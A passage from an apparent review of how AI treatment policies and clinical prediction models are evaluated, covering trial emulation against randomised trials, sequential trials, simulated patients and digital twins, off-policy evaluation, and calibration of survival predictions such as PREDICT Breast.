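Matching removed most of a large false benefit in LEADER, but in IMPACT the database estimate showed an effect in the opposite direction from the trial result. Patients in the IMPACT trial stopped their existing treatment, which can briefly make lung disease worse, and few patients in ordinary care do that. The trial and the database study therefore measured somewhat different effects, and their results might have disagreed even with perfect adjustment for confounding.

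The main explanation for close emulations' better agreement with trials is that their designs differ less from those of the trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a later analysis of 29 of the pairs, supports this. Starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier drugs and delayed effects accounted for much of the disagreement between trial and database results. However, Wang and Schneeweiss defined close emulation after starting the project, and they caution that design differences, chance and confounding are hard to separate. They also chose trials that looked feasible to emulate, so a typical database study would not achieve the correlation of 0.82.

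Two of the 32 trials were still running when the team made its estimates. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the team estimated a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial later found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared the cardiovascular risks of two prostate cancer drugs, the team estimated 1.35 and the trial found 1.28. These predictions are stronger evidence than a match with a published result, because nobody could have adjusted the analysis to fit the trial's findings. PRONOUNCE was a weak test, though, because its confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79 and almost any plausible estimate would have fallen inside it.

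### Results since 2023, especially in cancer

Wang, Tang and colleagues' review covers a much wider range of work, with 106 comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation between emulation and trial estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. Emulations did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than trials, but individual pairs could differ considerably. Twenty-nine of the comparisons came from RCT-DUPLICATE, so the review is not fully independent confirmation of that project's results.

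Every emulation in the review came after the trial it copied was published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. Researchers may have left failed attempts unpublished. Wang and colleagues cite an older review of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated benefits, though weaker designs may explain part of that difference.

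Insurance databases rarely contain the stage, tumour markers and fitness scores that guide cancer treatment, so cancer studies often use hospital records instead. Several teams have tried to reproduce KEYNOTE-189, a trial that added the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy for metastatic lung cancer. The trial's hazard ratio for death was 0.49. *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial* obtained 0.95 from electronic health records, which suggests almost no benefit. *Oncology Trial Emulation Using Real-World Electronic Health Record Data* (Levy, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) obtained 0.89 from one set of records and 1.18 from another.

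The trial's progression result was easier to reproduce than its survival result. Its hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.52, and Levy and colleagues found 0.64 and 0.81. One possible reason, which matters for treatment sequences, is that survival also depends on what patients receive after progression, and many who start with chemotherapy alone may get immunotherapy later. The earlier study lists this crossover as a possible explanation, along with confounding by indication and inaccurate diagnoses in the records.

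*Real-World Emulation of Landmark Lung Cancer Trials*, a study of a population-based cancer registry, reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that the benefits seen in four trials, including KEYNOTE-189, could be closely approximated in ordinary patients who would have qualified for the trials. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own records will reproduce trial results because another dataset did.

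Broader reviews of cancer emulations also give mixed results. *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* found 54 studies but only ten comparisons with a matching trial, and the results agreed in six of them. Only one of the 54 was prospectively registered. *Emulations of oncology trials using real-world data* (2025) judged eight of 13 benchmarked studies to be at serious risk of bias, mainly from confounding.

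*Emulating Comparative Oncology Trials With Real-World Evidence Studies (ENCORE)* (Weberpals, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) describes the direct successor to RCT-DUPLICATE in cancer. The project is designed to emulate 12 trials in four databases of cancer patients' records, with registered protocols and agreement criteria set in advance. One of the trials is FLAURA, which compared a newer targeted drug with two older ones as the first treatment for EGFR-mutated lung cancer. Bozcuk and colleagues' system chooses between similar drugs, so if the emulation matched FLAURA's result, that would help to show that such records can support the system's first-line advice. It would provide little evidence about keeping the newer drug for later.

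### Estimating the value of a decision rule

These benchmarks compare treatments given to whole groups, but a policy gives different treatments to different patients. Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials*, estimate how much a rule would improve on current practice:

clinical utility = E[Y(f)] − E[Y]

Here f is the rule, E[Y(f)] is the average outcome if everyone were treated according to the rule, and E[Y] is the average outcome under current practice. The comparison matters because even the best rule an algorithm can find may be no better than what doctors already do, especially if doctors use information that is missing from the data.

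Hruza and colleagues applied this to 1,966 Danish patients with rheumatoid arthritis who were switching from their first drug. Follow-up started at the switch, and the rule could use only measurements available by then. The choice was between conventional drugs and biologics, newer drugs that target particular parts of the immune system. The outcome was a blood marker of inflammation measured three to twelve months after the switch.

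The machine-learned rule did about as well as current practice. A simple rule based on 2023 guidelines, which gave biologics to patients whose inflammation marker was 10 mg/L or more, seemed to do better than current practice. The evidence for this is weak, because only 124 patients received biologics and their median marker level was 8.9 mg/L, so at most 62 of them could have met the threshold. Hruza and colleagues built the learned rule as a demonstration, so its failure to beat current practice is weak evidence about more sophisticated systems.

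Hruza and colleagues' simulations also show that confidence intervals from weighting can be unreliable in small samples. When a rule was no better than current practice, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with 2,000 patients, but only about 30% with 200. The method covers a single decision, and they leave sequences to future work, partly because treatment under current practice also changes after the first choice.

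### When no trial contains the sequence

Benchmarking against a trial supports a new estimate if the trial's question and the new one share their main difficulties. A lung cancer registry that reproduces the result of a trial of first treatments probably records deaths reliably and captures many of the reasons doctors choose one drug over another. Those strengths carry over to other comparisons among similar patients. If the records fail to show a survival benefit that a trial has established, they are a poor basis for finding new ones.

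The RCT-DUPLICATE team said in its project statement that consistent matches with trial results would increase confidence in later studies that have no trial for comparison. Slides from Duke-Margolis (2022) quote this statement but add that emulating a hypothetical trial is a fundamentally different task. Researchers often emulate hypothetical trials. Of the 541 papers that Wang, Tang and colleagues excluded after reading them in full, 446 reported such emulations.

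A benchmark of first treatments doesn't test for new sources of bias at the second decision in a sequence, such as side effects from the first drug. Errors can also cancel out in the benchmark. Suppose a new drug looks five percentage points better than it is because fitter patients receive it and their fitness isn't recorded, while patients in ordinary care lose five points of benefit by stopping it early. The estimate will match the trial exactly. If patients in the new comparison keep taking the drug, only the first error remains and the estimate will be five points too high.

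Researchers can benchmark each step separately, against one trial of first treatments and another of treatments after progression. Agreement with both trials is more convincing than agreement with one, but patients in the second trial may have started on different drugs from those in the proposed sequence. Researchers can also check control outcomes, where they know roughly what result to expect. In RCT-DUPLICATE, two antiplatelet drugs should have led to similar rates of hospital admission for pneumonia, but the database gave a hazard ratio of 0.83, which suggested that the groups differed in some other way. Researchers can use control outcomes even for a new sequence that has no matching trial. However, these checks are imperfect, because five of the six emulations with unexpected control results still agreed well with their trials.

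Automation allows many more emulations but does not remove these problems. TRIALSCOPE uses language models to organise medical records before estimating treatment effects. RAPS's *TRIALSCOPE using AI to scale real-world data* reports criticism in an accompanying editorial that TRIALSCOPE's simulations did not go far enough in dealing with unmeasured confounding.

### Trials that randomise at each decision

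A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial tests treatment sequences directly by randomising patients at each decision point. The trial would randomly assign the lung cancer patient a first treatment and, if the tumour progressed, randomly assign one of the suitable second treatments.

Stone and colleagues reported an early example of a cancer trial that randomised patients twice in *Postremission Therapy in Older Patients With De Novo Acute Myeloid Leukemia* (2001). They gave all 388 patients standard chemotherapy, then randomly assigned them to placebo or a growth factor that stimulates white blood cells. Of the 205 who went into remission, 169 were well enough for a second randomisation, between the drug cytarabine alone and a more intensive combination of cytarabine and mitoxantrone.

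The trial therefore contained four strategies, such as "growth factor, then cytarabine alone on remission". A patient who never went into remission had followed both strategies that began with their first assignment. To estimate a strategy's outcome, an analyst counts these patients once and counts each patient randomised to the strategy's second treatment twice, because the other half received the alternative. This resembles the copying of records described above, but the trial set the 50% probability, so unrecorded differences between patients cannot bias the second choice. The analyst must also decide what each strategy prescribes for the 36 patients who went into remission but did not enter the second randomisation.

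The growth factor did not increase remissions, and it made no difference to relapse after either second treatment. Median survival without relapse was 11 months with cytarabine alone and 10 months with the combination, which was more toxic. Two separate trials could have compared the treatments at each stage, but they would have shown less directly whether the first assignment changed the effect of the second.

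These trials are rare and costly partly because fewer patients remain at each stage. Only 44% of Stone's patients reached the second randomisation, so a trial that needed 400 patients at that stage would have to enrol about 920. It would also have to follow them through several treatments, and a new drug could make the comparison outdated before the trial ended. Drug companies, which pay for many cancer trials, have little reason to test sequences that include competitors' products. Long trials also lose patients. Thompson and colleagues report that high rates of dropout and switching between treatments left several long trials in dialysis patients inconclusive.

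Even a large trial of this kind can compare only a few strategies, whereas an AI policy may use dozens of measurements to choose among many treatments. The trial's data can still help to evaluate such a policy if the policy chooses only among treatments the trial offered. Randomisation then guarantees overlap, and the analyst knows the treatment probabilities instead of estimating them from doctors' behaviour. With two equally likely options at each of two decisions, about a quarter of the patients who reach both will have received the treatments the policy would have chosen.

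## Testing on simulated patients

A computer simulation can give the same virtual patient a hundred treatment sequences, including dangerous ones, and record the result of each, whereas a randomised trial gives each patient one sequence and can take years. Researchers use simulators to train policies and to test them. However, the simulator's assumptions determine how a virtual patient responds, so a wrong assumption about a drug produces a wrong result no matter how many patients the program simulates.

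### Three kinds of simulator

Some simulators consist of equations for physiology or drug action. Drug developers often combine pharmacokinetic equations, which describe how a drug's concentration in the body rises and falls, with pharmacodynamic equations, which describe the effects of that concentration, for example on white blood cell count. Other simulators use logical rules instead, such as "if this protein is active, the cell repairs its DNA".

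In a statistical model of disease states, patients move between a few categories. For the lung cancer patient, these might be "stable on the first treatment", "progressed" and "dead". If 6% of stable patients progress and 2% die each month, about 37% will still be stable after a year (0.92¹²). Health economists use the same kind of model to estimate the costs and benefits of whole pathways.

A program can also learn a simulator from patient records by estimating how measurements usually change after each treatment. The AI Clinician's simulation worked this way, counting how often patients moved between its 750 states. Learned simulators require less knowledge of biology, but they can reproduce confounding by indication in the records. Equations based on laboratory experiments are less prone to this, though they can leave out processes that nobody has measured.

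### Fitting and checking a simulator

To build a simulator for the lung cancer patient, modellers would first decide what to represent, such as the tumour's size, the patient's fitness and each drug's side effects. They would then adjust unknown quantities, such as the tumour's growth rate, until the virtual patients resembled real ones. The growth rate must also vary about as much between virtual patients as between real ones. Otherwise, the simulator could get the average right but miss the people who do unusually well or badly.

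A close fit is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any dataset. Modellers therefore fit the simulator to one set of outcomes and use it to predict another. For example, they could fit it to tumour scans from one trial, then predict survival in a second trial whose results they had not used.

Validators also need to compare whole outcome curves, because a simulator can match a trial's median survival and still be useless for deciding when long-term survivors can stop the drug. For example, half the patients might die within 12 months in both the simulation and the trial. If the simulated risk of death stays constant, 25% of the virtual patients will be alive at two years and about 3% at five. But some patients on immunotherapy live much longer, and the trial might have 15% alive at five years.

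Treatments outside the range of the data used to fit a simulator are its hardest test. Two simulators may fit data on doses up to 100 mg equally well but disagree about 200 mg, because one assumes the effect keeps rising with the dose and the other assumes it levels off. A new order of drugs poses the same difficulty, since data on a drug as a first treatment don't show how well it works on a tumour that has become resistant to another drug. Modellers can test a simulator on a new order by using it to predict the results of a trial of that order before they are released.

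### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The strongest case for simulated patients comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin and patients must inject or pump it. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova wrote equations for how glucose enters the blood from food and the liver, how the body uses it, and how insulin under the skin reaches the blood. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting simulator, which had 300 virtual patients divided equally among adults, adolescents and children.

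In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of programs that set insulin doses from glucose readings. A team whose program performed well on the virtual patients could then ask to start human trials. The FDA did not accept simulation as proof that a program works in people, so manufacturers of automated insulin pumps still had to run clinical trials.

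The original simulator modeled responses to meals and kept insulin sensitivity constant throughout the day. It did not cover exercise, infections, type 2 diabetes or the long-term damage that diabetes does to the eyes and kidneys. Its developers later added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, and made insulin sensitivity vary over the day. They also compared simulated glucose curves with curves measured after meals in a clinical trial, the kind of whole-curve check described above.

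This success in diabetes will be hard to repeat in other fields. A sensor can measure glucose every few minutes, and the effect of an insulin dose appears within hours, so modellers can compare thousands of predictions with measurements from a single patient. In oncology, the next scan may be two or three months away, so modellers have far fewer measurements per patient to check their predictions against.

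### Digital twins of breast tumours

A digital twin is a simulator whose settings match one patient. In 2026, Jasmin Fisher's team at University College London reported twins of tumours from 31 patients with triple-negative breast cancer, a cancer whose cells lack the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs target. In *Digital twins of cancer patients could help doctors find better treatments*, Ralls explains how the team built them.

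The team read 191 research papers and drew a map of 142 genes, proteins and cell processes, with 379 arrows showing which ones switch others on or off. Each point on the map can be off, low or fully on, and two of the points represent whether the cancer cells die and whether they keep multiplying. The team adjusted the map until it reproduced all 160 laboratory results from another 33 papers. Because the map was fitted to these results, the perfect match is little evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

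The patients had taken part in PARTNER, a trial of chemotherapy before surgery, with or without the drug olaparib. The team entered each tumour's mutations into the map and simulated the treatment the patient had received. The prediction was correct for 23 of the 31 patients (74%). These were 10 of the 14 whose cancer disappeared completely and 13 of the 17 whose cancer did not.

With 31 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from about 57% to 86%. A program that predicted an incomplete response for everyone would have been right for 17 patients (55%), six fewer than the twins. The difference is probably not just luck, because predictions unrelated to the outcomes would do this well or better only about once in 100 attempts. The results therefore suggest that the twins contain some information about response, but the sample is too small to show whether they are accurate enough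 to guide treatment or whether they work equally well for tumours with different mutations.

To look for drugs that might have helped, the team next took the 13 twins that had correctly predicted an incomplete response and switched off each gene in turn. For 12 twins, at least one added drug improved the simulated response. For 10, the simulation predicted that the cancer would disappear completely, eight with one added drug and two with a pair. The most common target was ATM, a protein that helps cells repair damaged DNA.

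None of these patients received the suggested drugs based on the simulation, because their trial had already ended. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يقترح علاجات جديدة لسرطان الثدي*, a news report in Arabic, relays the researchers' warning that the simulations do not prove the drugs would work. The 74% figure doesn't show that they would either, since it measures predictions about the treatments patients actually had. Switching a gene off in a program is also simpler than blocking it with a drug, which may work only partly and can harm healthy cells. Fisher expects doctors to sometimes reject a suggestion as too toxic.

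Restricting the search to correct twins makes the results look more useful than they would be in a clinic, because nobody knows before treatment which twins are wrong. The program predicted an incomplete response for 17 patients, but the cancer disappeared in four of them. A doctor who had added a drug for all 17 would have exposed those four to extra side effects for no gain in response.

*The PARTNER trial of neoadjuvant olaparib with chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer* reports that, among 559 patients, cancer disappeared in 51% of those who received olaparib and 52% of those who did not. Researchers could also test the map against this result by building twins for a representative sample of patients and simulating both treatments for each. On average, olaparib should make almost no difference. A large simulated benefit would reveal an error in how the map represents the drug,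 even if most individual predictions were correct.

Tumours also change during treatment. In the one case where the search found no useful drug, the tumour contained three distinct groups of cancer cells. A sample taken after treatment contained a fourth, with two changes linked to resistance. A twin built from the first biopsy could not have included that fourth group. Doctors would probably need a new biopsy and an updated twin to choose a second treatment.

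Researchers have also built twins from MRI scans. *MRI-based digital twins to improve treatment response of breast cancer* (2025) fitted equations to scans of 105 patients with the same type of breast cancer. The twins distinguished complete from incomplete responses with an area under the curve of 0.82.

A digital twin study of pancreatic cancer had a stronger design, because the company that made the predictions, Concr, did not see the outcomes. Researchers in Toronto compared its predictions with results from a randomised trial of two chemotherapy regimens (Cambridge Enterprise, *Independent test shows Concr’s 'digital twins' predict whether chemotherapy will control*, 2026). They could assess 115 of the 160 trial patients. The cancer shrank or held stable in 76% of those for whom Concr had predicted this and in 48% of the others. The area under the curve was 0.74, meaning that, given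 one patient whose cancer came under control and one whose cancer did not, the twins would rank them correctly about 74% of the time.

Patients were assigned to regimens at random, so the Toronto results also bear on the choice of treatment. Those who received the regimen that Concr's system favoured had a 26% lower risk of death. This is closer to the evidence a doctor needs than a correct prediction about a single regimen. But the announcement comes from an investor in Concr and gives no confidence interval for the 26%, and nobody used the predictions to choose treatments.

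### Learning to dose givinostat

Simulators can train policies as well as test them. In *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025) used one to learn how to dose givinostat, an experimental drug for polycythemia vera. In this slow-growing blood cancer, the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. Too little givinostat leaves the counts high, while too much can push platelets or white cells dangerously low. A complete response means that platelets, white cells and the share of the blood made up of red cells are all within their target ranges.

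De Carlo and colleagues used pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic equations that earlier researchers had fitted to clinical data. Every 28 days, the policy chose one of seven daily doses from 50 to 200 mg, usually moving at most one level at a time. The reward was higher when the three measurements were stable, near the middle of their ranges, and in range for more of the cycle.

In the first version, the reward fell to zero whenever a severe toxicity occurred. The learned policy then tended to give low doses, which rarely caused severe toxicity but often failed to bring all three measurements under control. De Carlo and colleagues softened the penalty, and the response rate rose. They tested this second policy on ten new groups of 98 virtual patients against the protocol that doctors designed for a planned trial. The second policy produced a complete response in 77% of patients and at least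 one severe toxicity in 40%, compared with 83% and 14% under the doctors' protocol. It started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day, whereas the doctors' protocol starts everyone on 100 mg.

De Carlo and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each of 98 virtual patients, restoring the original penalty. The table compares all three approaches on those patients.

| Result over eight months | Doctors' protocol | One learned policy for everyone | A separate policy for each patient |
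|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response at the end | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| At least one severe toxicity | 12% | 44% | 0% |
| Median days until a stable response | 105 | 99 | 47 |

The results in the last column depend on knowledge that no doctor has. De Carlo and colleagues trained each separate policy on the same virtual patient they later tested it on, and the equations described that patient's response perfectly from the first day. Before "treatment" began, the policy could therefore learn by trial and error that a patient tolerated 200 mg. When they changed the reward to favour a complete response at eight months, every virtual patient had one. With real patients, doctors would have to estimate the response from blood tests during treatment, and those tests would contain errors.

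De Carlo and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose updating each patient's model as results arrive. This would mean retraining the policy between a blood test and the next dose, but training the 98 separate policies took 26 days on their computer. They knew of only one similar system, for the anaesthetic propofol, that had been tested outside a simulation.

The result for the single policy is more informative because that policy was tested on new virtual patients. Even with the correct equations for the disease, reinforcement learning did not beat a protocol written by doctors. The two versions of the reward also show how much the balance between benefit and harm depends on a penalty the designers choose.

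### Language models and simulated diabetes

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) tested algorithms on simulators of chemotherapy, combined radiotherapy and chemotherapy, sepsis and diabetes. Luo added noise, missing measurements and differences in how virtual patients responded to drugs. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms performed inconsistently as these conditions changed, so an algorithm that scores well in one version of a simulator may not score well in another.

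Luo also asked language models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families to choose insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. Some prompts included clinical knowledge about insulin, and some told the model to reason step by step. When the prompt included that knowledge, the language models sometimes matched or outperformed the reinforcement-learning systems, which usually needed extensive engineering to use the same information.

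The models also confused units and chose unsafe doses. Unit errors are especially dangerous in diabetes because countries report glucose on different scales. A reading of 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL) is moderately high, while 10 mg/dL would be a life-threatening low. Luo's case studies also examined how the models reasoned about insulin's delayed effect. A system that ignores the delay may give a second dose too soon because glucose is still high, causing a dangerous drop hours later.

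An average score can hide such errors, since good control on most days can outweigh one lethal dose. A simulator is well suited to finding them because researchers can repeat the same situation thousands of times and count the worst results without harming anyone. Newer language models may make fewer unit errors, but their developers would have to show this with a similar test.

### Comparing off-policy estimates with known outcomes

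Researchers can run a proposed policy on every patient in a simulator and see what happens, which they can't do with hospital records. They can also generate artificial records under a different policy, apply off-policy evaluation to those records, and compare the estimate with the true simulated outcome.

Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) built the benchmark *EpiCare* for this purpose. Its virtual patients move between hidden disease states, and the doctor sees only their symptoms when choosing a treatment at each visit. As in much of medicine, courses of treatment are short and most of the reward comes at the end.

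Hargrave and colleagues trained policies with five reinforcement-learning methods and evaluated them with five kinds of off-policy evaluation. Several estimators standard in medical research performed poorly when checked against the true outcomes. The learned policies could improve on the simulated standard of care when trained on enough data, but not when trained on the small or moderate amounts typical of medical studies.

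EpiCare simulates an invented disease, so its error rates don't apply directly to sepsis or lung cancer. An estimator that works in EpiCare could still fail on hospital records with unrecorded confounders. Failure in EpiCare is stronger evidence than success, because the researchers know the simulator's rules and can rule out bad record-keeping as the cause. Before using an estimator on real patients, a team could build a simulator that resembles its own data in size, length of treatment and overlap, and check the estimator's results against the simulator's known answers.

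### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Training searches for the policy with the highest simulated reward, and errors in the simulator can raise that reward as easily as real benefits can. If 100 policies would all give 70% survival in real patients, but the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest-scoring policy will appear to give about 75%. This false gain tends to grow as the program tries more policies. *Virtual Tumors Enable Prediction of Personalized Therapeutic Combinations*, a study of simulated lung tumours, anticipates testing hundreds of thousands of options per tumour, which would make the problem severe unless researchers tested the highest-scoring options on separate data.

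Systematic errors cause larger problems. Vasopressors raise blood pressure but can also deprive the fingers and gut of blood. If a simulator includes only the first effect, a policy rewarded for normal blood pressure will learn to give too much. Testing the policy in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake, because the simulator leaves out the harm. De Carlo and colleagues' study has this limitation, since the training and test patients came from the same equations.

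One remedy is to use several simulators that rest on different assumptions. A team can train a policy in one and test it in the others, or choose the policy with the best result in its worst simulator. If policy A gives 85% survival in one simulator and 65% in another, while policy B gives 75% in both, a cautious team would prefer B. The method fails if all the simulators omit the same side effect.

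Another remedy is to penalise treatments or patient states that are rare in the data:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Designers choose λ, the weight of the uncertainty penalty. They often estimate uncertainty from how much several models disagree about what will happen next. A large λ keeps the policy close to current practice. However, the penalty does not protect against a harmful pattern that is common in the records, because uncertainty is low for familiar patterns.

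### Altering records to test a policy

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) studies toxic mimicry, in which a program learns from patient records that the sickest patients need less support. This could happen when doctors withdraw vasopressors from a very ill patient after deciding with the family to stop life-prolonging treatment, but the records don't show that decision.

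Researchers compared two systems on intensive-care records of sepsis patients. The first learned to copy clinicians' doses, and its input included each patient's earlier doses. The second did not receive earlier doses as input, gave more weight to unusual treatment choices, and included a penalty on high predicted values for treatments missing from the records. The first system was better by the usual measures. It copied clinicians' doses more accurately, and fitted Q-evaluation gave it a slightly higher value, 65.3 compared with 63.4.

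Ren and Liao then altered the records and watched how the recommended doses changed. In the main test, they set every patient's lactate to the same value, changed nothing else, and repeated this at 15 levels from very low to very high. Lactate tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen, and sepsis guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. As lactate increased, the second system's average treatment intensity rose steadily, by about 10%. The first system's fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels before partly recovering.

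Another test lowered blood pressure on its own, then while also raising heart rate and lactate. The second system raised vasopressor doses more steeply when all three signs worsened, while the first system responded almost identically in both situations. On a newer set of records, the first system gave less vasopressor to patients with all three signs than to those with low blood pressure alone.

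These audits can reveal behaviour that a single value estimate hides, and they don't require anyone to predict what would happen to the patient. But they have weaknesses. The lactate test combined fluids and vasopressors into one number for "treatment intensity", so it can't show which of them fell. Very high lactate with otherwise unchanged measurements may also describe a patient who could not exist, in which case a strange recommendation may not matter.

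The cause also remains uncertain. The records had no labels for decisions to stop treatment, so Ren and Liao could not confirm that the first system had learned from those patients. The two systems also differed in several ways. Ren and Liao designed both the audits and the system that passed them, and the lactate and blood-pressure tests used one training run of each system. Most importantly, the audits check only whether a policy moves in the direction guidelines suggest, so a policy can pass and still give the wrong dose.

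### How much evidence a simulator needs

In 2023, the FDA published nonbinding guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. Under this guidance, a manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then assesses the model's risk based on how much the decision will depend on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence that the model is credible.

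The guidance lists several kinds of evidence, including checks that the software solves its equations correctly and comparisons with laboratory tests or patients. It distinguishes a model's fit to the data used to build it from its agreement with independent data. By this standard, the breast cancer twins' match to the 160 laboratory results used to build them counts as fitting, while the comparison with 31 patients comes closer to validation.

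The FDA limited the guidance to models based on physics or biological mechanisms, so it does not cover a stand-alone machine-learning model such as a simulator trained on hospital records. The guidance's reasoning about risk can still help a hospital decide what evidence to ask for. If researchers use the breast cancer twins to choose which drugs to test in a laboratory, a wrong suggestion wastes time and money, and 23 correct predictions out of 31 may be enough to begin. A wrong suggestion could injure a patient if an oncologist relies on it to add an ATM inhibitor to chemotherapy, so the evidence for that use would have to include people who had received the drug.

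## Calibration of predicted survival and side effects

Patients offered a treatment sequence usually want to know their chances of surviving two years and of having a severe side effect. Many systems estimate such probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If a system gives each patient in a large group a 60% chance of surviving two years, about 60% of them should survive that long.

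Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, define calibration formally. Let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, X the patient's characteristics and f(X) the predicted probability. The model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it produces:

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p

### Measuring calibration

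The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio. If a model predicts an average risk of death of 20% for 500 patients, the expected number of deaths is 100. If 120 patients die, the ratio is 1.2, and the model has underestimated the risk.

Large errors can cancel out and still give a ratio of 1. Suppose a model gives half the patients a 10% risk of death and the other half 90%, when the true risks are 25% and 75%. The average is 50% either way, so the ratio is 1, but every prediction is off by 15 percentage points.

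A calibration curve shows how closely predicted risks match observed risks. The analyst sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups (often ten), and plots the observed risk in each group against the average prediction. A well-calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal.

The calibration slope summarises the same pattern in one number. The analyst converts each predicted risk to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival, and fits a line relating outcomes to predictions. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out by the right amount. In the example, the slope is 0.5 because the predictions are twice as far from even odds as the true risks. A slope below 1 often means the model learned chance patterns in its training data. The calibration intercept shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall, and ideally it is 0.

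Predicted survival is also hard to check because some patients leave the records before anyone knows whether they lived for two years. Suppose 100 patients start treatment and 20 die in the first year. Another 20 move away at the end of that year, and 15 of the remaining 60 die in the second. Leaving out the 20 who moved gives a two-year survival of 45 out of 80, or 56%, while counting them as survivors gives 65%.

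The Kaplan–Meier method counts each patient for as long as their records last. If 80 of 100 patients survive the first year, 20 of those survivors then move away, and 45 of the remaining 60 survive the second year, estimated two-year survival is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. This estimate is correct if the patients who moved away had the same prospects as those who stayed, but too high if they left for a hospice. Analysts can adjust for this by giving more weight to remaining patients who resemble those who left, but only if the records contain the characteristics that matter.

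### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The area under the curve (AUC), which researchers often report as a model's accuracy, depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every predicted chance of survival were ten percentage points lower, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same.

PREDICT Breast is an online tool that predicts survival with different treatments after surgery for early breast cancer. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* compared two versions in 5,424 patients at a Chinese hospital. Version 2.2 ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.771 against 0.756 for version 3.0. But its predictions of five-year survival were 7.3 percentage points too low on average, compared with 2.0 points for version 3.0. For cancers without oestrogen receptors, version 2.2 was 13.7 points too low, while version 3.0 was almost exactly right.

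Overestimating mortality can change treatment. For example, a clinic might offer chemotherapy when predicted five-year mortality without it exceeds 10%. If its tool overestimates mortality by five percentage points, a patient whose true risk is 8% would receive a prediction of 13% and might have chemotherapy as a result.

Version 2.2 of PREDICT became less accurate partly because treatment improved. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, which introduced version 3.0, compared both versions' predictions with cancer registry data. In one group of 87,182 patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive cancer, 2,228 died of breast cancer within five years. Version 3.0 predicted 2,262 deaths and version 2.2 predicted 3,527, giving observed-to-expected ratios of 0.98 and 0.63.

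Other validations show how much calibration depends on the patients. *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* measured the average gap between predicted and observed risk for both versions in 3,015 Swedish patients. *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival* used a large Dutch cohort.

| Patients | Measure, in percentage points | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 or 3.1 |
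|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | Predicted minus observed five-year survival | −7.3 | −2.0 |
| Swedish, aged 40 or under | Average error in five-year mortality | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Swedish, aged 40 or under | Average error in ten-year mortality | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Dutch | Predicted minus observed ten-year survival | −1.6 | +1.9 |

The newer version was much more accurate for young Swedish patients at five years, but its error at ten years was still about five points. In the Dutch cohort, the two versions were about equally accurate overall but erred in opposite directions. The older version tended to be more accurate for patients over 75, so updating could make predictions worse at a hospital that treats mainly older patients.

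The largest of these validations, *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts*, covered 221,636 Dutch and 84,928 Swedish patients. The calibration slope was 1.01 for the Dutch patients and 1.05 for the Swedish patients, with intercepts of 0.13 and 0.04. With a slope of 1, an intercept of 0.13 means that patients with a predicted ten-year mortality of 20% have a true mortality of about 22%. PREDICT's probabilities were therefore close to correct for groups, but the AUC was only 0.75 in both countries, which means it often gave a patient who died a lower predicted risk than one who survived.

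Researchers can test the calibration of the probabilities that a language model writes in its answers by fixing the prompt and settings, collecting the stated probabilities for patients whose outcomes the model has not seen, and plotting a calibration curve. Because the model may give the same patient 60% on one run and 75% on the next, they need to decide in advance whether to test a single answer or the average of several.

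### Predicting survival under each treatment

All of these validations compare predictions with what happened to patients under the treatment they received. A patient choosing between two treatments needs to know the chance of survival under each, which is harder to check because no patient's records contain both outcomes. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) cites a review of 13 studies that had made such predictions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

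Checking the prediction for each treatment only in the patients who received it can make a correct model look wrong. Suppose 200 people are waiting for a liver transplant. Without one, 60 of the 100 sickest would die within three years, and so would 20 of the other 100. A model that uses only age and diagnosis gives everyone a 40% risk of death without a transplant, which is correct on average. Surgeons then transplant 80 of the sickest patients and 20 of the others. Of the 100 patients left without a transplant, 12 of the 20 from the sickest group die, as do 16 of the other 80, so the death rate is 28%. The model appears to overestimate the risk by 12 percentage points.

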